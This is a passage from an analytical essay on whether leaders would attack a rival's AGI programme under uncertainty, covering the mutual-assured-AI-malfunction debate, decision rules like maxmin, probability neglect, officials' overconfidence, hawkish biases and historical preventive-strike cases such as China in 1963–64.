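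A decisive advantage need not lead to conquest, either. Oscar Delaney, writing for IAPS, distinguishes an advantage that makes victory almost certain from one that also keeps the winner's losses small. A state with only the first kind might prefer to trade with its rival. The rival would be rash to count on this, but beliefs about the size of the advantage seem to matter. In a RAND exercise, they influenced how seriously participants considered options that could destabilise relations with China.

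The second step is true but proves little. Nobody can show that the chance of domination is negligible, but the same is true of the chance that an attack would end in nuclear war. A chance can also be well above negligible and still too low to justify an attack. In the earlier example with possible escalation, attacking had an expected loss of 25 units, so a leader who relied on best guesses would attack only if the chance of domination was above 25 per cent. A leader who attacked at a lower percentage would have to treat a small chance like a large one, as the US vice-president Dick Cheney reportedly did with terrorism in his "one per cent doctrine".

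On the third step, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections run from months to years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. The longer timeline helps the case for deterrence but undermines the case for attacking now, because a leader can wait to see whether a recursion starts if the rival will still be vulnerable for months afterward. Waiting is more dangerous if the rival could hide the project, harden it, or use its new AI to block an attack. Mazarr expects that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could use the AI to block an attack.

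The final step assumes that an attack would work. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller doubt this, because neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They also doubt that the threat would deter a rival, since a state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage has lost the project anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily. They also say that security at most AI laboratories is lax and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Their points support the view that sabotage could slow a project, but ending one would be much harder. A delay is of limited use to a leader who fears permanent domination, unless it gives the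 leader's own state enough time to catch up.

Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the chain of events behind MAIM. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a US monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would mount attacks that set American AI back by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is about 25 per cent. If each estimate could be off by 20 percentage points either way, the combined chance could be anything from 8 to 58 per cent. The attacks he has in mind include cyberattacks and covert sabotage, and he considers missile strikes much less likely.

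The RAND critics worry most about escalation. Nobody could be sure when a rival's project had become dangerous, so each side would watch the other obsessively and might misread what it saw. They call the likely result "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could drive states to attack too early or by mistake. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leading models. But they blame these dangers on the race to superintelligence, and think MAIM would reduce them through graduated steps of sabotage, inspections, and talks about "redlines", the thresholds that would trigger an attack. Both sides expect ambiguity to provoke attacks, but rely mainly on strategic reasoning and give little evidence about how leaders behave.

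Hendrycks and Khoja also defend vague redlines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test that threshold. A vague redline restrains the state that is racing, because it doesn't know how far it can go. Uncertainty about that state's progress affects its rival instead, and may lead the rival to attack or to wait. A government can clarify its own redline with a statement, but it needs its rival's cooperation, or good spies, to learn about the rival's progress.

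### Precaution as a rule

Some leaders may act on the worst case deliberately, following a principle such as the maxmin rule or, in environmental policy, the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states a weak version of the precautionary principle. It holds that, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version is weak because it removes an excuse for inaction without requiring any particular action. *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence*, the essay in The Dispatch that doubts whether anyone can define AGI, similarly concludes that policymakers should still take precautions against the worst outcomes before it is too late.

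The case for attacking needs a strong version, in which the mere possibility of catastrophe requires action. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner asked when it is reasonable to choose the option with the best worst case. He took three conditions from John Rawls and added a fourth:

- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about any gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
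- The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.
- The threats they are considering are realistic.

A rival's AGI meets Gardiner's first condition fairly well, and whether it meets the fourth depends on who is right about sudden monopoly. Waiting meets the third because it could end in domination, but attacking could end in nuclear war, which is at least as hard to accept. Attacking therefore isn't the cautious option, because it doesn't guarantee a tolerable outcome. A programme to make the country harder to dominate fits the conditions better, since it costs relatively little and is much less likely to cause a catastrophe.

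The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong principle forbids everything, because acting and not acting can both carry a risk of serious harm. He argued that people think it guides them only because they notice some risks and overlook others. A leader who applied it consistently to a rival's AGI could neither attack nor leave the rival alone. Gardiner's conditions partly answer the objection by limiting the rule to cases where one option is tolerable even at its worst, but a leader may have no such option.

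In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers equally bad. Because the worst cases are tied, the United States has to compare their probabilities, and it goes ahead. Even a leader who wanted to avoid relying on doubtful probabilities would have to use them here.

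### Fear of a vivid outcome

Leaders may also focus on the worst case without following any principle. Sunstein used the term "probability neglect" for reacting to how bad an outcome would be with little regard for how likely it is. The best-known evidence comes from Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). In one experiment, students imagined a 1 per cent or 99 per cent chance of either losing $20 or receiving a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The table shows the median amount they would pay to avoid the outcome.

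| Outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Students would pay 18 times as much to avoid a nearly certain loss of money as to avoid an unlikely one, but less than one and a half times as much when the outcome was the shock. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that people who have strong feelings about an outcome respond to the possibility of it and give little weight to its probability. This resembles the likelihood insensitivity in experiments with unknown odds, but here the size of the effect depends on the kind of outcome.

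The students knew the odds exactly, so the experiment is direct evidence about risk but not about ambiguity. People may ignore a probability even more readily when nobody can state it, but Rottenstreich and Hsee did not test this. The Many Labs 2 project (2018) repeated another of their experiments, about a kiss from a film star, with thousands of participants and did not find the original effect. Emotion may also not be the cause. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov (2010) argued that people can easily multiply a sum of money by a probability but have no number to multiply when the outcome is something like a shock. Their explanation would apply to AGI even if leaders felt calm about it, because nobody has a figure for how bad domination would be.

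Vividness can also change the estimate itself. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1973) used the term "availability" for people's tendency to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. In a study by Eric Johnson and colleagues (1993), people offered about $14 for flight insurance that covered only terrorism and about $12 for insurance that covered death from any cause. The second policy covered everything the first did, but terrorism is easier to picture than "any cause."

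### Why the two routes need different remedies

Advisers can reason with a leader who follows a rule such as maxmin. Such a leader would cancel a planned attack if inspections lowered the highest plausible chance of domination far enough, or if new information showed that the worst case from attacking was worse than the worst case from waiting.

Neither argument is sure to persuade a leader who is reacting to a vivid fear. Suppose the leader treated domination as the students treated the shock, with payments rising linearly with probability between the two amounts. Evidence that cut the estimated chance of domination from 40 to 1 per cent would then reduce what the leader would pay to avoid it by only about 15 per cent.

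Sunstein doubted that telling frightened people a risk is small would help much, because discussing the danger keeps it in their minds. He thought changing the subject and letting time pass might work better. For governments, he favoured institutions that weigh costs and benefits before responding to public alarm. The equivalent for AGI might be a compulsory delay before any order to attack, or a requirement to describe the results of attacking in as much detail as the results of waiting. A delay would do less to stop the maxmin leader, who would reach the same conclusion a week later and might have missed the best moment to act.

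A frightened leader can use precaution as a justification, so it may be hard to tell which kind of leader one is dealing with. One test is to present good evidence that the threat is smaller than it seemed and see whether the leader's position changes.

### Planning for the worst without attacking

A leader can take the worst case seriously without attacking because of it. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Matan Chorev and Joel Predd of RAND recall how the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset an American president's agenda. Policymakers could have foreseen many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms the events could take, and then had to respond in a hurry. Chorev and Predd's argument for planning does not depend on the worst case being likely.

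Frelinger and Mueller's resilience strategy, AGI Rideout, takes a similar approach and draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr makes the Cold War comparison more explicit, arguing that MAD kept the peace because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on first strikes for enforcement. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States also monitor China's progress closely, avoid falling decisively behind and protect its own infrastructure.

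However, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a state that wanted to stop one could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney notes that people who prefer MAIM to an American race might even want data centres to be in remote places, so that sabotage would kill fewer people, and to have less than the highest level of cybersecurity, so that cyberattacks would still work.

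Hardening therefore makes an attack less attractive to a leader who weighs the likely results, but a leader determined to remove a frightening threat may respond by choosing a more violent method.

### Making rivals less afraid

A leading state can also try to reduce its adversaries' fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two main difficulties. First, penalties for breaking a promise may look large today but small compared with what a state could gain once it had a decisive advantage. Second, intentions change, because new people take office and power may change the people who hold it.

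Patell and Guest think ambiguity makes the task easier. An adversary may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one, and that it would use one to destroy other states. Suppose the adversary's leader puts the chances of these three possibilities at 80, 80 and 50 per cent, which makes the overall threat 32 per cent. If attacking has an expected loss of 25 units, as in the earlier example, this leader attacks. If American restraint lowers the third chance to 30 per cent, the overall threat falls to 19 per cent and the leader waits, even without fully trusting the United States.

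A maxmin leader is harder to reassure. If each of the three chances could be as high as 90 per cent, the worst-case loss is 73 units from waiting and 55 from attacking, so the leader attacks. Restraint that improves the leader's best guess does not change this decision unless it also lowers the highest plausible figure. If it lowered that figure to 60 per cent for the third chance, the worst-case loss from waiting would fall to 49 units and the leader would wait.

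Patell and Guest describe two types of measure that could help. "Costly signals", such as public promises that would be embarrassing to break, give information about American intentions or change American incentives. "Foreclosure guarantees" would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy its adversaries even if it wanted to. The maxmin leader would probably need foreclosure guarantees, but Patell and Guest call some of the more effective mechanisms highly speculative, partly because they rely on technology that does not yet exist.

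Mutual restraint also fails if each side assumes the worst about the other. Katzke and Futerman model the race as a "trust dilemma", in which both states would rather hold back together than race, but neither wants to be the only one holding back. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability *q*, then

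value of holding back = 10*q*

value of racing = 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*

Holding back is better whenever *q* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent, so only a little trust in the rival is needed to justify it. But a maxmin leader will race unless they can rule out every value of *q* below one ninth, which is difficult when the rival is secretive.

### The worst case of an attack

The four-step argument leaves out the worst case of attacking. A leader who considers the worst case of both attacking and waiting may well wait, as the maxmin leader did in the example with escalation. Delaney lists fear of fierce retaliation and escalation among the reasons China might hold back, especially from strikes on American soil. The argument leads to an attack only if the leader finds domination worse or more likely than war, or doesn't think about war.

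Leaders probably find war harder to ignore than domination because it is more vivid. People have seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and leaders have come close to using them since. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, recall that President Kennedy put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis ending in war at "1 in 3 to even". In 1983 President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". He added that the country must keep a deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war.

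Nobody has seen a state dominate the world with AGI, and a gradual loss of power to a rival may feel more like losing $20 than like an electric shock. If leaders react as Rottenstreich and Hsee's students did, even a small chance of nuclear war will weigh heavily on them, while their response to the threat from AGI will depend more on how likely they think it is. Probability neglect would then favour restraint rather than, as is usually assumed, attacks based on the worst case.

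The dangers of AI may not remain abstract. Mazarr expects a series of frightening incidents, such as an attempt to make an AI-designed pathogen or an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure. He thinks few would come from another great power, so they would give leaders a vivid picture of terrorism or loss of control, and only indirectly of domination by a rival. However, a leader might not separate these dangers, and could blame the rival's large AI programme because it would be the most obvious target.

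Fear of war deters leaders less from covert sabotage than from a missile strike, and a leader could start with sabotage without picturing where it might lead. If the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, the fear of starting a war would restrain them even less, and Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would then seem less outlandish.

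## Leaders who are too sure to notice the ambiguity

Both arguments assume that leaders notice they don't know the odds, whether they hold back because the results of an attack are unclear or attack because nobody can rule out domination. But a leader may think the answer is obvious, one way or the other, and never weigh the ambiguity.

Mitzen and Schweller (2011), in *Knowing the unknown unknowns*, connect the onset of war with misplaced certainty, their term for treating a doubtful judgement as settled. Two enemies can make this mistake at once. DeWees (2018) recounts in *The Psychology of Perceiving Uncertainty* that in early 2003 Saddam Hussein was certain that American intelligence knew he had no weapons of mass destruction, while George W. Bush was certain that Saddam had them.

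Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that certainty about an opponent's military strength favours peace when the available information justifies it. War can become more likely when leaders and advisers are more certain than their information justifies.

Misplaced certainty differs from ambiguity aversion because people can dislike unknown odds only if they realise the odds are unknown. It also differs from ordinary overconfidence, which is a matter of degree. An overconfident official might put the chance of a rival building AGI first at 90 per cent when the evidence supports 60. That official still sees a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and might plan for it, whereas an official with misplaced certainty sees no chance of being wrong and so no reason to plan for it.

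Leaders who talk about uncertainty may also be too sure of themselves. *Taking Uncertainty Seriously* describes modern "national security states" that call the world dangerously uncertain yet trust too much in their own ability to foresee and prevent threats.

### How often confident officials are right

The largest public collection of probability estimates by national security officials suggests that they often feel surer than they should. Friedman surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners between 2015 and 2023, and reports the results in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). The officials were studying at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College and two similar institutions in Canada and Norway. About three quarters were serving military officers, and the rest were civilians from bodies such as foreign ministries and intelligence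 agencies.

Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements were about the present, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

| Chance the officials gave | How often the statements were true |
|---|---|
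| 10% | 32% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 95% | 62% |

In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study open to the public, events that forecasters gave a 95 per cent chance happened about 85 per cent of the time. The officials came closest to misplaced certainty in their most extreme answers. Roughly one in seven of their numerical answers was 0 or 100 per cent, and more than a quarter of those were wrong.

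Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between an estimate and the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. The statements that officials rated at 90 per cent were true 57 per cent of the time, so those answers scored on average

0.57 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.43 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.354

If the officials had said 60 per cent instead, they would have scored 0.246. Someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25, and 68 per cent of the officials did worse. They could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

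The officials also tended to overrate the likelihood of whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that the Islamic State (ISIS) had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more. The average answers to the two versions should add up to about 100 per cent, but across 280 questions they came to 110. A leader who asks how likely a rival is to gain a decisive advantage may therefore end up with a higher figure than one who asks how likely the rival is to fail and subtracts the answer from 100.

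Friedman treats these quick survey answers as first intuitions, and officials presumably take more care over real decisions. He cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were too cautious, and suggests that their working environment may have overcorrected a natural overconfidence. People also look more overconfident when the questions are hard. But members of the public who took one of the same surveys were about as overconfident as the officials, so professional experience doesn't seem to have helped much.

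### What two minutes of training changed

Before the survey, Friedman gave 689 of the officials, chosen at random, a text that took about two minutes to read. It explained that earlier participants had been too confident and that almost all of them would have scored better by being less certain. Another 643 officials went straight to the questions.

The answers of officials who read the text were on average 23 percentage points away from 50 per cent, against 28 points for the others. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, and Friedman attributes 91 per cent of the improvement to their greater caution. This is a good result for two minutes of reading, but their average score was still worse than that of someone who answered 50 per cent every time. They also took the survey straight after reading the text, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

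Friedman advises officials to treat something they think likely as closer to 60 per cent than 90, and something they think unlikely as closer to 40 per cent than 10. This advice can favour action as well as restraint, because overconfidence can make a threat seem too small as well as too large. In the earlier sabotage example without escalation, acting lost 15 units, and a leader who put the chance of domination at 10 per cent expected to lose only 10 by waiting. If events given such estimates happened 32 per cent of the time, as they did in the survey, the expected loss from waiting would be 32 and the leader should act.

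Leaders cannot use the survey figures to correct their estimates of rare events, though. A leader who raised every 1 per cent estimate of the chance of nuclear war to 40 per cent would be making a new mistake.

### Biases that favour hawks

Overconfidence alone doesn't determine whether a leader will attack, because the leader may be too sure of a threat or too sure of being safe. Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon think that errors of judgement mostly push in one direction. Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, argue that when a hawk and a dove give a leader conflicting advice, common biases make the hawk more persuasive than the evidence warrants. They list seven:

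- **Positive illusions.** People overrate their abilities, their control over events and their prospects.
- **The fundamental attribution error.** People explain others' behaviour too much by character and too little by circumstances.
- **The illusion of transparency.** People overestimate how clearly others can see their intentions.
- **Loss aversion.** Giving something up hurts more than gaining it pleases, so concessions seem too expensive.
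- **Risk seeking in losses.** People gamble to avoid a sure loss, which prolongs conflicts.
- **Pseudo-certainty.** People plan for a merely possible conflict as though it were sure to happen.
- **Reactive devaluation.** An offer seems worse because a rival made it.

The evidence for the attribution error includes a 1967 experiment in which Edward Jones and Victor Harris showed people essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even readers who knew that the writer had been assigned a side tended to think the essay reflected the writer's own opinion. Similarly, a leader who sees a rival building data centres may infer that the rival wants to dominate, and overlook the possibility that it fears falling behind. If the rival then slows down, the leader may decide that the rival had no choice. The leader's view of the rival stays the same in both cases, so this bias could help misplaced certainty survive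 contrary evidence.

More thought doesn't necessarily help. Kahneman and Renshon describe an experiment in which people spent several minutes imagining the motives and strategies of the other players in a computer game. They became more suspicious of their partners and more confident in their mistaken judgements.

Most of this evidence comes from experiments unrelated to international conflict, and Kahneman and Renshon present the biases as hypotheses for historians to check. They also concede that suspicion is sometimes correct, as it would have been towards Hitler in the 1930s. Their claim that the biases almost all favour hawks seems too strong when applied to AGI. Omission bias, if it exists, favours leaving a rival alone. Positive illusions could too, since a leader who overrates their own country's AI programme may see no need to sabotage anyone else's.

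### Groups and experienced advisers

Leaders rarely decide alone, but group discussion may not correct individual errors. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Joshua Kertzer and colleagues (2022) tested individuals and groups for three biases: reactive devaluation, risk seeking in losses and the tendency to assume that others' harmful acts are deliberate. Groups were about as biased as individuals, whether or not one member was in charge. These are only a few of the biases on Kahneman and Renshon's list. Friedman mentions other research in which groups with diverse views did reduce errors, while groups of like-minded people sometimes moved to more extreme positions.

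Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, argues that presidents who know foreign policy are better at overseeing their advisers and getting varied advice, and that experience also affects how thoroughly advisers gather information and how much a president prefers policies that appear certain. She compares the two Presidents Bush, who had many of the same advisers in their wars against Iraq, and concludes that the son's inexperience made his advisers' biases worse. In her view, an experienced team can't make up for an inexperienced leader. Two wars are not many to generalise from, and she accepts that experience can also make people overconfident.

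Experience in one subject is also hard to transfer to another. Saunders cites research in which chess masters struggled when the pieces stood in random positions. A president with decades in foreign policy would know what to ask about a rival's likely retaliation but might accept an adviser's confident claim about AGI without question. The competence effect could make this worse if the president's confidence in judging rivals extended to judging their technology.

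According to Schub, leaders and advisers most often exaggerate the precision of their information when the officials who run diplomacy do not help make the estimate, or when the leader has no combat experience. The first condition would hold if a small group of technical specialists and intelligence officers assessed a rival's AGI programme in secret.

### Numbers instead of vague words

When General Stanley McChrystal asked for 40,000 more soldiers for Afghanistan in 2009, he told President Obama that sending them offered "the best prospect for success". *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) points out that the best option may still have too small a chance of success to be worth taking. Asking for a numerical probability would reveal this problem. Yet the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts in 2015 not to express likelihood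 in percentages, and official guidelines offer terms such as "likely" and "remote" instead.

The main objection to numbers is that they suggest more precision than anyone has. Leaders might mistake an analyst's guess for a measurement, approve risky operations too readily and stop looking for information. Friedman and colleagues tested these concerns on 208 students, mostly senior officers, at an advanced US military college. The students read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Some saw the chances described in words and others saw percentages. In one version of the rescue, it was "likely", or 65 per cent, that the hostages were at the suspected site. If they were, it was "very likely", or 80 per cent, that special forces could bring them out alive.

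Seeing numbers did not make the officials more willing to act, but the evidence that it made them more cautious is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Across all the scenarios, support for action was only 0.10 points lower on a seven-point scale when officials saw numbers, a difference that could easily be chance. Each of the three scenarios had three versions with different odds. Only one of the nine versions, the rescue with middling odds, showed a clear effect, with support 0.92 points lower when officials saw numbers.

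One result in nine could be due to chance, but a second group of 199 officials also read the same case. Their average support was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while their support for waiting for more information was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Among 1,458 members of the public, numbers reduced support more consistently.

Friedman and colleagues do not settle the reason. One possibility is that numbers let people combine the chances of each step in a plan. If there is a 65 per cent chance that the hostages are there and an 80 per cent chance of saving them if they are, the chance of success is 52 per cent, little better than a coin toss, whereas "likely" followed by "very likely" sounds promising. Forecasts about AGI can mislead in the same way. Delaney considered each of the three steps behind MAIM more likely than not, but the chance of all three was only about 25 per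 cent.

In another experiment, however, estimating in numbers made officials less accurate on average. They judged 35 questions on foreign policy, and those who answered in percentages had Brier scores about 14 per cent worse than those who used words. The percentage group gave extreme answers more often, so numbers seem to have magnified their overconfidence. The weakest estimators accounted for most of the gap, and officials who scored better than the median showed no clear difference. Different ways of scoring the words reduced the gap to between 6 and 11 per cent.

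In his 2025 study, Friedman concluded that the choice between words and numbers did not meaningfully affect his results, because officials were overconfident with both. His figures are still compatible with the earlier finding. Statements that officials called "almost certain" were true 68 per cent of the time, and those called "remote" were true 12 per cent. That record looks better than that of officials who answered 90 or 10 per cent, though the comparison is rough because each term covers a range of probabilities.

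### Showing policymakers the range

Supporters of numbers can answer the charge of false precision by arguing that analysts can give a range, or all their estimates, instead of a single figure. In *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues tested how policymakers respond to ranges and sets of estimates. Their 217 participants were attending the 2015 Paris climate conference, where Berger and Bosetti also ran their urn experiment. More than half were active negotiators.

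Participants first gave probabilities for four ranges of warming by 2100. They then saw what climate models predicted for a particular emissions path, and gave new probabilities for that path. Each person saw the forecasts in one of three formats. The simplest showed the average forecast and a box containing 90 per cent of the models' forecasts. Another added dots for the models outside the box, and the most detailed showed every model as a dot.

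Most participants moved towards the models' forecasts, and 19 per cent adopted them almost exactly. But on average they stayed closer to their own earlier estimates than to the forecasts, and 18 per cent did not change their answers. The most detailed format worked best for three of the four temperature ranges. Participants found all three formats equally credible, including the one that showed the full disagreement between models.

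For comparison, Bosetti and colleagues tested 140 European business students, who started with similar beliefs but moved closer to the models. The format made no difference to the students. The policymakers had been more confident in their first estimates, but their resistance may also have had other causes. Negotiators may have hesitated to contradict their country's position, and some participants may have doubted that emissions would follow the path in the question.

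An adviser could present AGI forecasts in the same way, with a dot for each expert. A leader who hears "1 to 40 per cent" can't tell whether 40 is one person's opinion or the view of half the experts, and under the smooth rule this difference can determine whether the leader attacks. But climate models are based on physics, while most of the AGI dots would be personal judgements, and plotting them on a chart could make them seem more reliable than they are.

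### Whether ranges solve the problem

When there are no similar past cases, an estimate such as 10 per cent is partly invented, as critics of numbers rightly say. But an analyst who calls domination "unlikely" is also guessing at its probability, and leaves the leader to work out what the word means. A numerical range at least shows the leader how uncertain the analyst is.

Friedman and colleagues' experiments give only limited support for using numbers, because officials in both groups read that the estimates were subjective and based on incomplete information. Numbers with this warning did not encourage recklessness, but a figure without one might still mislead a busy leader.

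An overconfident analyst will probably make a range too narrow. Readers may also choose the part of the range that suits them, remembering the 1 per cent if they already think AGI is hype or the 40 if they fear it. Nathan Dieckmann and others studied this danger in *Seeing What You Want to See*, which Bosetti and colleagues cite.

A range can also change what a careful leader does. In the sabotage example without escalation, the best guess favoured waiting, but the full range led the maxmin leader to attack. Revealing ambiguity to a leader who had not noticed it could therefore cause an attack. This is a good reason to give ranges for the consequences of attacking as well, which led the same leader to wait, but it is not a good reason to hide the original range.

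### Certain that AGI is hype, or certain that it is imminent

Suppose one official is certain that AGI is hype, and another is certain that it is imminent and will let a rival dominate. Neither sees any ambiguity. A third official is sure that AGI is imminent but thinks the chance that it would let a rival dominate is between 10 and 50 per cent. The table uses the earlier figures, in which attacking leads to a loss of between 17 and 55 units, depending on the chance of escalation.

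| What the official believes | Loss from waiting | Loss from attacking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is hype | 0 | 17 to 55 | wait |
| AGI is imminent and will bring domination | 100 | 17 to 55 | attack |
| AGI is imminent, but its effects are unclear | 10 to 50 | 17 to 55 | depends on the rule |

In the first two rows, every decision rule gives the same answer. If AGI is hype, waiting is better at every probability in the range, so even a leader who followed the inertia rule and had already ordered the attack would cancel it. If domination is certain, attacking is better at every probability in the range, so a leader who followed the inertia rule would attack even if the default were to wait. Ambiguity about escalation remains, but it is too small in this example to affect either decision.

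An attack becomes the obvious choice only when an official is sure both that AGI is coming and what its consequences will be. The official in the third row, who is sure only that it is coming, would wait under the maxmin rule but attack on a best guess of 30 per cent. The two judgements are easy to confuse, because someone who has been right about the speed of AI progress may sound just as convincing about its effect on the balance of power.

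A leader who is certain that domination is coming can appear to be following the maxmin rule, just as a leader who doesn't believe in AGI can appear cautious. Certainty and the maxmin rule both lead to an attack, but what leaders say at the time can help to distinguish them. A leader acting on the worst case says that the country can't take the chance, while a leader with misplaced certainty says that the danger is coming.

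## Past decisions on preventive attack under poor evidence

On several occasions, governments have considered attacking a rival's weapons programme while knowing little about it, and much of what leaders and their advisers said is now public. The table compares four cases using the same four questions.

| Case | Unknown about the threat | Unknown about attacking | Default | What leaders said about probability |
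|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | when China would test a bomb and how it would behave afterwards | whether the known sites were all the sites; whether China would retaliate | China tests its bomb | Kennedy called a nuclear China "intolerable" but gave no odds |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | whether Iraq had banned weapons and would use or share them | what would follow Saddam Hussein's fall | containment, though by March 2003 arguably invasion | Cheney said there was "no doubt" |
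| Syria, 2007 | whether a reactor belonged to a weapons programme | whether Syria would retaliate | the reactor starts up | Bush cited his agencies' low confidence |
| Iran, 2025 | whether Iran would decide to build a bomb | whether bombs would reach the buried sites; how Iran would respond | talks continue | Trump said Iran was "very close" |

### China, 1963–64

President Kennedy wanted to stop China from getting the bomb before anyone in his government had studied closely what a Chinese bomb would change. In January 1963 his national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, told CIA director John McCone that the president thought a nuclear China would be intolerable and wanted to be ready to act. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified papers to reconstruct what followed. Bundy later dismissed it as "talk, not serious planning or real intent",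 but the papers show that the Pentagon drew up plans for air attacks and that the CIA discussed commando raids with Taiwan.

American intelligence about China's nuclear programme was poor. Analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers' first bombs had. They mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor, and thought the uranium plant at Lanzhou was far from finished when it was only months from producing enough for a weapon. In July 1963 they guessed that China would test a bomb in early 1964 at the soonest, and more probably later in 1964 or in 1965. They added that China could test at any time if it had another reactor they had not found.

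In August 1964, satellite photographs showed a Chinese nuclear test site that could be ready within two months. Analysts still expected no test before the end of the year, because Baotou could not have made enough plutonium by then. On 15 October, CIA scientists revised the estimate to within six to eight months. China tested a bomb the next day, using uranium instead of plutonium.

The analysts had acknowledged the gaps in their information. But nearly all their estimates relied on the same assumption about plutonium, so a wider range of dates would not have corrected the main error. An agency that expected AGI to come only from the largest data centres could make a similar mistake.

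The date of the test mattered little to the decision. McCone (1964), in *Memorandum for the Record*, describes a lunch on 15 September at which the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, said that knowing when China would test was not important for policy, because he knew the test was inevitable. The advisers were arguing about what a Chinese bomb would do to American interests. In terms of the earlier sabotage example, the probability was close to one, and the advisers disagreed about whether the loss would be 100 units.

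Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, had argued in a 1963 study that the loss would be much smaller than Kennedy feared. The United States could strike China with nuclear weapons but China could not strike back at American territory, so Johnson thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that China would use them first unless it was under serious attack. He expected some political damage, as neighbours might try harder to please China, but thought American reassurance could contain it. Robert Komer, who worked for Bundy, reported that if the study was right, there would be less incentive to attack.

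Johnson then examined the attack itself in the State Department's *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action* (1964). He considered four methods:

- **An American air attack** would need a great many flights to destroy the targets completely.
- **A Taiwanese air attack** was beyond Taiwan's abilities, and the United States could not convincingly hide its help.
- **Sabotage by agents inside China** was impractical because there were no such agents.
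- **A parachute drop of about 100 Taiwanese saboteurs** could do great damage to a site without destroying it.

Even a successful attack might miss undiscovered sites. It would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground behind better air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia. Officials still referred to the study after the test, when George Rathjens summarised its four methods in *Destruction of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (1964).

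Soviet cooperation would have removed some of these unknowns. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it could determine whether an attack led to escalation or quick Chinese acquiescence. American officials raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador in May 1963, with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that July and with the ambassador again in September 1964, but failed to secure cooperation each time.

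By the last of these meetings, President Johnson had already approved his advisers' recommendation to let China test a nuclear weapon rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". The advisers would reconsider if fighting broke out with China.

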